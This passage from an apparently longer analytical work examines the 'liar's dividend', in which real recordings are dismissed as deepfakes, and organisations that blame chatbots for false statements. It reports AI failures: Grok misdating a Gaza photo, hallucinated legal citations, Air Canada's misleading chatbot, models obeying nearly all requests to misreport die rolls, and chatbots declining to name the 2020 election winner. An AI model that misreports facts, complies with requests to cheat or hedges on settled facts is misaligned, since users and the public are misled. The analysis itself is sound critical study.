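People can also protect a story by dismissing the evidence against it. Suppose a resident films the crack in the Mill Road bridge on her phone and plays the video at the council meeting. The head of highways replies that anybody can make a video like that with AI. This is evasive use even though no AI system has produced anything, because his reply depends only on the audience knowing that convincing fakes exist.

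In a 2019 article, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit liars get from dismissing real evidence as fake the "liar's dividend". *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024) summarises the theory that false claims that genuine recordings are fake become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become. Warnings about deepfakes may therefore help liars as well as their audiences.

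People made such denials before the technology existed. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. The same excuse is easier to believe now that forging a voice no longer takes skill and effort.

### How much doubt is reasonable

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat the dividend as a problem of inference. The deniability of a genuine recording is the probability that a reasonable viewer gives to its being fake. Their viewer sees a recording that has no provenance record but has passed a deepfake detector. Its deniability is

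D = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f)]

where π is the share of circulating recordings that are fake, s is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. The remaining term, c, is the share of genuine recordings that someone has signed with a provenance record, which they assume nobody can forge.

Suppose 10,000 recordings are in circulation and 3,000 are fake. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine recordings, so 300 fakes and 6,650 genuine recordings pass. If nobody signs anything, the chance that a recording that passes is fake is 300 in 6,950, or about 4 per cent. Signing removes genuine recordings from the unsigned pile but leaves all the fakes in it.

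| Genuine recordings signed | Unsigned genuine recordings that pass | Fakes that pass | Deniability of an unsigned recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,650 | 300 | 4% |
| Half | 3,325 | 300 | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 665 | 300 | 31% |

The number of fakes is the same in every row, yet the resident's unsigned video is about seven times as easy to deny in the last row as in the first. Signed recordings have no deniability on these assumptions. Darapaneni and colleagues see this as intended, since it gives people a reason to sign. But it disadvantages people who can't. A press office can sign its videos, but recordings that embarrass powerful people often come from bystanders, who may have old phones or may send the clip through WhatsApp, which strips signing data from files by default.

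A weaker detector increases deniability. If it catches 70 per cent of fakes, deniability is 12 per cent with no signing and 58 per cent when people sign nine in ten genuine recordings. A false alarm helps a liar even more. In the earlier example without signing, the detector flags 2,700 fakes and 350 genuine recordings, so a viewer should think a flagged recording is about 89 per cent likely to be fake.

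Someone who wants to dismiss a real photograph as AI-made can also try several detectors until one flags it. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested five detection methods on 200 real photographs and 200 AI-generated images. Of the real photographs, 28 per cent were flagged by at least one method, but only 2 per cent by two or more. Requiring two methods to agree still caught over 91 per cent of the AI-generated images. A flag from one detector is therefore poor evidence if the person reporting it chose the detector.

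The formula leaves out everything the viewer knows about the particular recording. Suppose an independent engineer says that she saw the crack herself, and she is ten times as likely to say so if the video is genuine as if it is fake. In the last row of the table, her statement lowers the odds that the video is fake from 300:665 to 30:665 and its deniability from 31 to about 4 per cent, which is enough to offset the missing signature. The denial should not change the odds if the head of highways would have called the video fake either way.

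Real viewers may not reason like this. They also respond to how common they think fakes are, and their estimate may be far from the true share. Darapaneni and colleagues cite evidence that fabricated content persuades few people who did not already agree with it. If so, the main harm may be that people feel entitled to disbelieve genuine recordings they dislike.

### Denials tested on American voters

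*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments run in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a reply in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation, while a comparison group saw no reply. One version of the reply stressed that it is hard to know what to believe, and another blamed political opponents.

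When participants read about the incident in text, the version about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average, and the version blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even people from the opposing party became a little less hostile. When participants watched a video of the incident, the claim helped in only one of four comparisons, which tested the version blaming opponents in November 2022.

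The politician called the evidence a deepfake only in the video versions. In the text versions, the politician disputed the story as false and misleading, so those results are not specifically about AI. Another experiment found that a claim of misinformation did better than an apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but not significantly better than a plain denial. Some of the measured dividend may therefore come from denying the story, whether or not the politician mentions misinformation.

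It is also unclear how much of the claims' effect came from changing what people believed. In the experiment with the clearest question, 44 per cent of those who saw no reply believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 per cent of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Belief did not change significantly in earlier experiments with a vaguer question. Schiff and colleagues suggest that some people may simply like a politician who challenges the media. The false claims did not reduce general trust in the media compared with no reply.

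### A German experiment with video

In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a much larger effect for video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants had to imagine seeing it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk, and then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

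Participants rated a politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. The two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. This difference is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the gain over an apology in the American text experiment.

The deepfake claim also made people more likely to think that the video was manipulated. On a scale where 4 meant undecided, the average rating for one politician was 5.21 after the deepfake claim and 4.09 after the apology. Even people who read the apology, which amounts to admitting the video was real, were on average undecided about whether it was manipulated.

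Greater suspicion of the video accounted for about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points), which suggests that most of the gain came from something else. The estimate is rough because it comes from a correlation between suspicion and leadership ratings.

#### Comparison group, date and material

The apology is the most obvious possible explanation for the different results. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video with silence, but Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had no silent group. If a silent politician would have received the same ratings as one who claimed the video was a deepfake, their experiment would have measured how much confessing lowered ratings rather than any benefit from lying.

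But an apology alone can't explain the result, because the American politicians lost little by apologising. What the politician apologised for probably matters too. An apology for an offensive remark may make a politician look decent, while an apology for apparent drunkenness at work comes close to admitting incompetence, and the German participants were rating competence. Schiff and colleagues instead asked whether people would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

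Grohmann and colleagues also point to a difference in familiarity. Participants found half of the American videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. The German participants watched strangers speaking a foreign language and had no stake in those strangers' careers.

The date may also have contributed to the difference. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of American participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, and the only successful denial of video came in the later experiment. However, the reply that stressed uncertainty, the kind the German study used, still failed against video in November 2022. The date could therefore explain the difference only if attitudes changed a good deal in little more than a year. This is possible, because image and voice generators spread quickly in that period, but neither study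 tests it.

The comparison group and the material together seem the most likely explanation. An experiment could separate their effects by showing the same videos followed by silence, a plain denial, a deepfake claim or an apology. Both studies predate the video generators of 2026, and the liar's dividend for video may have grown since.

### Two denials on one day

On 1 September 2025, a video spread online that showed someone dropping a black bag from a second-floor window of the White House. Bennett (2025), in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*, reports that a White House official said the video showed a contractor doing maintenance. Hours later, President Donald Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI-generated and that the windows do not open. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, he also said, "If something happens that's really bad,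 maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

Newsday (2025) reports that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, found the shadows in the video physically consistent. He also found no AI watermark, but this is weak evidence because many fakes have none. The video mattered little, and Trump may not have known what his staff had told reporters, so the incident is a poor example of a calculated lie. His remark about blaming AI may have been a joke, but it accurately described the tactic of dismissing real evidence as AI-made.

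Also on 2 September, the US government released a video of a military strike on a speedboat and said the strike had killed 11 members of a Venezuelan gang. Daily Excelsior's *The president blamed AI, embraced doing so* quotes Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, who called the footage "very likely" AI-made and described its "almost cartoonish animation". The interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, made a similar claim.

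The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reports that journalists from the Venezuelan outlet El Pitazo then spoke to relatives and neighbours, who confirmed that 11 men had died when their boat was destroyed. Their accounts serve the same purpose as the engineer's in the bridge example. They are far more likely if the strike happened than if someone invented it, though they do not authenticate every frame. The denial also harmed the families, who had to persuade people that the dead had existed while still mourning them.

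### Sudan's leaked recording and its missing general

A false claim that a real recording is AI-made can fail to persuade people. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions to recordings from Sudan's civil war. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed in a post that AI had generated a leaked recording of him and two others. Investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed coded 105 of the most-liked comments on the post. Of these, 91.4 per cent expressed distrust of Ardol's claim and only two (1.9 per cent) expressed belief in it.

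Many commenters thought AI could not yet produce three overlapping voices with inside jokes and local slang. Others brought up Ardol's reputation or told him to stand by what he had said. If commenters mostly judged the recording by its technical quality, better voice generators would make it easier to dismiss a real recording as AI-made, though a bad reputation would still count against him.

Commenters also rejected a recording that was fake, but seldom because it sounded fake. In March 2024 an Israeli presenter posted a recording in which a cloned voice of Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, appeared to plan an attack on civilians. Of 106 comments, 82.1 per cent were distrustful, but only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified concerned AI. Many commenters distrusted the presenter or supported the army. Some believed the recording was real and defended what they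 thought the general had said.

The same habits led people to doubt genuine footage of Hemedti, the commander of the rival Rapid Support Forces. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that later footage of him was AI-generated. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after the rumours, and 47.4 per cent distrusted it or were unsure. Some of them may not have blamed AI, since other rumours involved a twin or a humanoid robot.

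Hemedti gained nothing from this doubt, and it did not depend on any single liar. Many people wanted him dead, and the possibility of AI gave them a reason to reject proof that he was alive. They used that possibility to support a story, even though no false AI output was involved. Mohamed found few deepfakes in Sudanese feeds, so people's doubts did not reflect how common fakes were. In March 2026, people also doubted genuine footage of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

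These figures are only a rough guide to Sudanese opinion, because the most-liked comments on X come from people who chose to reply and whose replies pleased others. Mohamed also warns that comments may not show what their writers believe. Still, the contrast between Ardol and Hemedti fits the experiments poorly, because a politician's own denial failed while a rumour that many people welcomed did well. An audience's existing wishes about what is true probably matter at least as much as the wording of a denial.

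### A chatbot's verdict on a real photograph

People who doubt an image increasingly ask a chatbot about it, and a wrong answer can look like independent confirmation of their doubts. In August 2025 the news agency AFP reported a case involving its own photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza. Users of X asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, where the picture came from, and Grok replied that it showed a girl in Yemen in 2018. Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had shared the photograph, was then accused of spreading disinformation.

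Grok did not call the photograph AI-made, but its answer was just as useful to anyone who wanted to deny what the picture showed. Some of Caron's critics may have sincerely relied on the answer, while others may already have doubted reports of hunger in Gaza and found support in it. AFP could refute the claim because it had a named photographer and a record of when and where he took the picture. A Gaza resident who posted a picture from her own phone would have had a much harder time refuting such a claim.

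A general-purpose model may match a photograph to a similar, more famous one without any information about when the photograph was taken. A link to an earlier publication of the same picture would be much better evidence, because the viewer could compare the two.

### Claims of fakery in court

In court, the side that offers a recording normally has to show that it is what that side claims. American federal courts set a low bar for this. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, and testimony from someone who was there may be enough. The jury then decides how much weight to give the recording. The other side doesn't have to prove that the recording is fake, but merely suggesting that it might be gives the judge little reason to exclude it.

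Goldstein and Lohn mention two attempts to dismiss evidence as deepfaked. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who faced charges over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, argued that the evidence against him was deepfaked. A jury convicted Reffitt in 2022. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that old remarks by Elon Musk about self-driving cars might be deepfakes. Reuters reported in 2023 that the judge had tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the remarks under oath, reasoning that Tesla's argument would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said in public.

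A claim that evidence is fake can help the side making it even if the court eventually rejects the claim. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) notes that such a claim can delay a case, force the other side to pay for experts and reduce the weight of good evidence. In a criminal trial, the defence needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. If the whole case depended on one recording, a deniability of 31 per cent would surely be enough to acquit.

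#### Synthetic doubt at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, and often depends on videos from places its investigators cannot reach. Dashti uses the term "synthetic doubt" for an objection that digital evidence may be AI-generated or AI-altered. The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor and forbids shifting it to the accused. This makes it difficult for judges to demand more from the accused than "this could be fake".

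Dashti proposes three stages:

1. The side offering the recording explains where it came from and how they preserved it, in as much detail as its importance requires.
2. The side objecting gives a specific reason for doubt, such as inconsistent versions, an unexplained edit or a detector alert about a particular segment. Pointing out that deepfakes exist is not enough.
3. If the reason is good enough, the judges look more closely. They may order disclosure of the original file, hear an expert, give the recording less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

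Dashti argues that this does not shift the burden of proof, because the accused has to explain an objection but not prove it. An accused who fails to explain it can still dispute the recording, and the prosecutor must still prove guilt. The court already requires the accused to give advance notice of an alibi, which doesn't oblige them to prove innocence. But Dashti accepts that requiring expert evidence before the judges will hear an objection would come close to breaking the rule against shifting the burden. He would also ask less of an accused who cannot see the original file because the prosecution holds it.

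The second stage may filter out less than Dashti hopes. Most videos shared on social media have been compressed or have lost some data, so a competent lawyer could find a specific fault in many genuine ones. Ali's results suggest that a lawyer who tried several detectors would often get an alert from at least one as well. Dashti's main protection against this is the third stage, where a weak objection might lead only to a request for the best available copy.

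He also warns against treating a missing provenance record as a sign of forgery, at least for older, reposted or conflict-zone material. This is consistent with the calculation in which signing made unsigned recordings easier to deny, as long as the judges compare a recording with others of the same age and kind. For example, the ICC's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied on social media videos of alleged executions. Almost nobody could have signed such footage in 2017, so c for that footage is close to zero even if most new recordings now carry signatures.

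No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind. Dashti's stages are a proposal, and he tests them only on imagined objections to evidence from past cases.

### Whether the dividend can shrink

Goldstein and Lohn, writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argue that the dividend depends on conditions people can change. They imagine a politician weighing the support that a false denial might save against the penalty if someone exposes it. In symbols, the lie pays when

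q × B > (1 − q) × K

where q is the chance that the lie survives, B is the support it would save, and K is the extra support lost if it fails. If a scandal would cost ten points in the polls and exposure of the lie another five, lying pays when q is above one in three. If a supporter with no official position makes the claim instead, exposure might cost the politician only one point, and the lie pays when q is above one in eleven.

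Goldstein and Lohn prefer provenance records to detectors for countering false claims that real evidence is AI-made, because even a small share of undetected fakes leaves liars room to argue. They note that improved detectors can test the same disputed video later, so the truth may come out eventually, though perhaps after the election. Provenance records will be less useful for bystanders' footage until ordinary phones and messaging services support them.

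They also want the public to get better at telling true from false, since people who merely become more suspicious may believe more false denials. News organisations could explain the liar's dividend before a scandal breaks and plan how to report a disputed recording. An experiment by Schiff and colleagues offers some evidence for this approach. A fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support, although that gain was small and the fact-check followed immediately.

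Other remedies would increase the penalty for candidates who falsely call real evidence fake. Parties could agree to withdraw support from them, and donors could criticise them publicly. Goldstein and Lohn doubt that this would deter everyone, since voters often forgive lies from their own side and a politician facing ruin has little more to lose. They also expect false denials to work best for people with good reputations, whose misconduct is harder to believe. Ardol's experience fits that expectation, because many people who rejected his denial already thought badly of him.

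## Blaming the AI and giving answers that assert nothing

The head of highways was telling the truth when he told the reporter that the AI had made a mistake about the Mill Road bridge. But by blaming the software, he admitted that the statement was false without having to explain why he repeated something he knew was wrong. He could also have avoided being found out by having a chatbot draft a courteous reply for the meeting with no claim about the bridge in it.

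### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied within a week, and spent months asking for a partial refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

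Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers records that the airline denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, without explaining why. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". That was his reading of a point the airline barely argued, though people often repeat that Air Canada called its chatbot a legal person.

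The argument failed because Rivers saw the chatbot as just another part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped much, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. The argument could have worked only if the chatbot itself could owe Moffatt the money.

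Air Canada also argued that the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another, and should not have to check one against the other. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

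The airline's weak case makes the decision less useful as a guide to other cases. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms it did not produce. Rivers mentions no error warning like those that helped OpenAI in the Georgia defamation case. A company with clear terms and better evidence might do better. A small-claims decision also does not bind other courts. Still, Rivers's main point applies to any chatbot a company offers its customers.

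### A correction that kept the falsehood

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), written by the judge, Lori Will, describes the Delaware dispute in which a lawyer corrected a brief by removing false quotation marks. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later their opponents reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version.

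The opponents pointed out that the new version still misdescribed some of the cases. On 29 January the lawyer complained that they should have raised the errors with him before telling the court. He insisted that the authorities he had cited "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

At least one citation in the corrected brief did not support the claim it was attached to. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. Will found no such idea in the case, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

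Someone who puts a false quotation from a court in a brief claims both that the court wrote those words and that its decision supports the point. Deleting the quotation marks withdraws only the first claim, which anyone can disprove by searching the judgment for the phrase. The falsehood was therefore harder to catch in the corrected brief than in the original, and readers might have trusted the corrected brief more because somebody had supposedly checked it.

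The council could do the same with the bridge. Suppose it corrected "The 2019 inspection of the Mill Road bridge found no structural defects" to "The council's 2019 records show no structural defects at Mill Road." The new sentence would be true, because nobody looked for defects that year, but it would still be paltering, since it would leave residents with the same false belief.

Will held that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check, whether to a paralegal or an AI program. She ordered the lawyer to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the claims, and whether he had read the judgments himself. Brinsa reports that she later fined him $2,500, after he accepted full responsibility. He had chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm was not penalized because it had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

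According to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), the court found a lack of care, so it would be unfair to treat the corrected brief as a deliberate evasion. But the brief would have had much the same effect as an evasion on a reader who trusted the correction.

Some lawyers hide their use of AI instead of blaming it. ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department's internal ethics office referred two of its lawyers for possible discipline in November. As Brinsa describes it, one of them had filed a document with fabricated quotations and told the court he had filed a draft by mistake, but did not mention AI. The ethics office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Admitting that AI wrote the quotations would also have meant admitting that he had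 not checked them, so he had a reason to hide it.

### Vague instructions and dishonest results

People can also leave themselves an excuse in advance by giving a machine an instruction vague enough that they may get a dishonest result without having asked for one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with die rolls in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. For each of ten rolls, participants saw the result in private and earned as many cents as the number reported. Honest reporting earned about 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

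In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine followed rules: the person chose what it should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learned from examples: the person chose one of three sets of past reports | About 50% |
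| A machine pursued a goal: the person set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Someone who cheats by setting rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, while someone using the dial only has to turn it towards profit and can still deny having asked for a lie.

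Deniability probably explains only part of the drop in honesty. Honesty fell by about 20 points even when people set rules, which spelled out the lie, and Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words. They had room to be vague, but only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and they were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. The dial may have encouraged cheating partly because it offered "maximize profit" as a ready-made choice.

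The models complied with requests to cheat more often than people did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Across this task and another about declaring income for tax, human agents complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of each person's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the compliance rates may not apply to current ones.

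The participants in these experiments wanted false reports, so the results don't show how often models hallucinate or how often people believe the hallucinations. Nobody confronted the participants afterwards, so the results fit the idea that people use a machine to keep a good opinion of themselves, but they don't show that blaming the machine would convince anyone else.

They do suggest how some false outputs might come about at work. A manager who asks for "the most reassuring account of our inspection record" may get an invented inspection without having asked for one, and may have little wish to check it. Köbis and colleagues mention a real writing tool with a similar problem, which the US Federal Trade Commission accused of turning vague guidance into specific but false customer reviews.

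### Whether blaming the AI works

Blaming an AI protects an organisation only if other people accept the excuse, and some observers do assign AI systems at least part of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, including a fake kidnapping by voice cloning and a harmful weight-loss plan. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself, and 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI.

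The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company. The range is wide because the figure depends on how one calculates the shift.

Suppose a juror divides the fault for a $100,000 loss as 40 per cent to the company, 10 to the user, 30 to the victim and 20 to the AI, under a rule that reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault. If the AI's share goes to the company, the victim bears 30 per cent and recovers $70,000. If it goes to the victim, the victim bears 50 per cent and recovers $50,000, or nothing in some American states, which bar recovery by victims who bear half the fault or more.

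Scaling the other three shares up to total 100 per cent would raise the victim's share to 37.5 per cent, even though the juror thinks no worse of the victim. Some of the measured change may therefore come from this rescaling. But the victim loses money whatever the reason, so blaming the AI can cost an injured person more than it costs the company.

People blame an AI more when they think it has a mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents such as an AI labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. The shares had to add up to 100, and the AI's larger share came mainly from the company's rather than from the programmers' or the government's. This is a correlation,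 in data from early 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged a story about a user who told an AI to make money and an AI that hacked bank accounts to do it. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome, at an average of 68 compared with 38 for the user. Only 50 people took part, and the AI in the story chose the crime by itself.

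Other evidence points the opposite way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned more responsibility for a morally bad outcome to a person who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another person. The study proposes perceived autonomy as the reason. That could also explain the bank example, where the AI chose the means and the user did not. If so, an organisation would benefit from describing its software as an independent agent, and a critic would benefit from describing it as a tool the organisation chose and set up.

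These studies measure how observers divide blame for an event. They don't compare an organisation that blames its AI with one that apologises or stays silent, so they can't establish whether the excuse helps. The evidence so far suggests that blaming an AI can work when people see it as acting alone, and may fail when a named person was also involved. The head of highways repeated the sentence himself in public, so his position looks weak.

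### Replies with nothing to check

An official who makes no false statement doesn't need to blame the AI for one. *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024) discusses a definition by the philosophers Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether his words truthfully answer the question under discussion. This suggests a simple test of a reply: list the possible answers to the question and see which ones the reply rules out.

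Suppose a resident writes to ask when the council last inspected the bridge. The answer "In 2014" rules out every other year, and "We have no record of an inspection" rules out a recorded one. "The safety of our structures is a priority, and we keep them under continuous review" doesn't rule out any date. If the resident thought there was a 50 per cent chance of an inspection in the past five years, this answer gives her no reason to change her estimate.

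People have always been able to write like this, but it took some effort. *A Commentary on Kiazad et al. (2025)* (2025), in *Group & Organization Management*, argues that workplace bullshit may take different forms now that employees use generative AI. One likely reason is that AI removes most of the effort. An official can produce three polite, relevant-looking paragraphs in seconds. The resident has to read them, notice that the date is missing and write again, and the official can then produce a second reply just as easily.

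Trevisan and colleagues tried to measure such language. They collected 1,000 articles from the scientific journal *Nature* and had ChatGPT write an article for each title. ChatGPT's articles contained invented data and long, vague passages. The researchers then trained two programs to tell the two sets apart, one by the words used and the other by their context, and both did so perfectly. The researchers report that the resulting measure also detects the political language that George Orwell criticised and the language of what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs".

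The comparison is suggestive, but the programs were trained to distinguish ChatGPT's prose from *Nature*'s, and a text can resemble ChatGPT's because it is empty or because it is not a scientific article. A measure of style would also miss falsehoods in plain language. The sentence reporting the invented inspection of the Mill Road bridge was short and precise, and would have been less harmful if it had been vague.

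Organisations do use chatbots for messages in which the wording matters more than the facts. In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee emailed students about a mass shooting at another university, with a note at the end crediting ChatGPT. Students objected, and the office apologised. The episode shows how readily an institution can have a chatbot write a message that people expect a person to mean, although it was not an evasion, because nobody had asked the university a question.

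The University of Kansas's *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* describes an experiment in which readers preferred company statements about a crisis when they were credited to a person rather than to AI. This gives companies a reason not to disclose AI drafting. It made no difference whether the statement gave information, apologised or expressed sympathy. A company may therefore lose little by leaving information out, although the sympathetic versions may have contained some facts too.

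### Divided evidence and divided opinion

Chatbots also give users answers that assert nothing. *Wired* reported in June 2024 that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot gave no answer when asked who had won the 2020 American presidential election, though several competitors answered correctly. In January 2025 journalists found that the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek would not answer questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. These examples are too few and too old to show how often current chatbots do this.

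An AI's refusal to answer can help someone avoid a fact, even though the exchange contains no false statement. A politician who disputes the 2020 election result can say that even a neutral machine won't confirm it, and an undecided user may conclude that the matter is open.

There is a good defence of hedging, however. When the evidence is divided, a confident answer misleads even if it later turns out to be right. Forecasters often judge stated probabilities with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. If the evidence supports a claim with probability p and the speaker states probability q, the average penalty is

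p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

If the evidence is evenly balanced, so that p is 0.5, stating 50 per cent gives a penalty of 0.25, the lowest possible, while stating 98 per cent gives about 0.48. If the evidence makes the claim 98 per cent likely, stating 50 per cent still gives 0.25, but stating 98 per cent gives only about 0.02. Someone who always answers "opinions differ" therefore gets the same mediocre score on every question, even when the evidence strongly supports one answer.

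One way to tell an honest hedge from an evasive one is to check whether the evidence is divided or only opinion is. Many Americans dispute the 2020 election result, but the certified counts and court challenges do not leave comparable evidence on both sides. By contrast, researchers who have studied the same cases disagree about how far chatbots cause delusions, and they can name the studies that would settle it. Someone who hedges honestly can usually describe the evidence on each side and what would change the conclusion, whereas someone who writes "some people have raised concerns" often can't say which people or what concerns.

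Some questions need to be split before they are answered. It may be beyond reasonable doubt that soldiers killed civilians in a particular town, while lawyers still disagree about whether the killings meet the legal definition of genocide. A chatbot that hedges on the whole question makes the killings seem doubtful too. Other questions depend on values. Engineers can estimate the risk from a cracked bridge, but a balanced answer is appropriate on how much inconvenience the town should accept to reduce that risk.

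On election night a chatbot may have only partial counts or outdated sources, so it is sensible for it to decline to name a winner and send users to the election authorities. Four years later, the same refusal no longer prevents a premature answer. A developer may still prefer it to angry complaints from one side, but that is a commercial reason and has no bearing on who won.

The test's weakness is that somebody has to judge whether the evidence is divided, and people who benefit from doubt can produce their own studies and experts. It is better to look at what the experts have examined, and whether those with access to the same records disagree, than just to count the experts on each side.

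Nobody had inspected the bridge at Mill Road, so there was no evidence about the crack. If the head of highways had told the meeting that the picture was mixed, he would have implied that somebody had looked. Saying "Nobody has inspected it" would have expressed just as much uncertainty, and it would have answered the question.

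## What reduces the harm: models, interfaces, professional duties and law

After the Mill Road affair, the council could buy a chatbot that gives no answer when it finds no inspection record, or one that displays the record next to the answer. It could discipline staff who repeat unchecked statements. Residents could press for a law that makes the council responsible for the answers its software gives them. These measures act at different points between the output and the harm, and most would have done more to help the clerk than to hinder the campaigner or the head of highways.

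Researchers have tested few such measures in practice. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on who is accountable for the output of language models and found that most proposed mechanisms are supported by argument rather than measurement. Many proposals call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, what evidence they use, or what authority they have to overrule it.

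### Abstention and its price

A model that abstains more often makes fewer false statements but also gives fewer useful answers. When GPT-5 answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, wrong answers fell by about 30 percentage points and right ones by 7, so the share left unanswered must have risen from about 7 to 44 per cent. If a right answer is worth v to the user, a wrong one costs c and a blank is worth nothing, the change pays when

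30c > 7v

or when an error costs more than about a quarter of what a right answer is worth. A lawyer looking for a precedent is far above that level. Someone settling an argument in a pub may be below it, and would mainly notice that the chatbot had stopped answering nearly half the questions.

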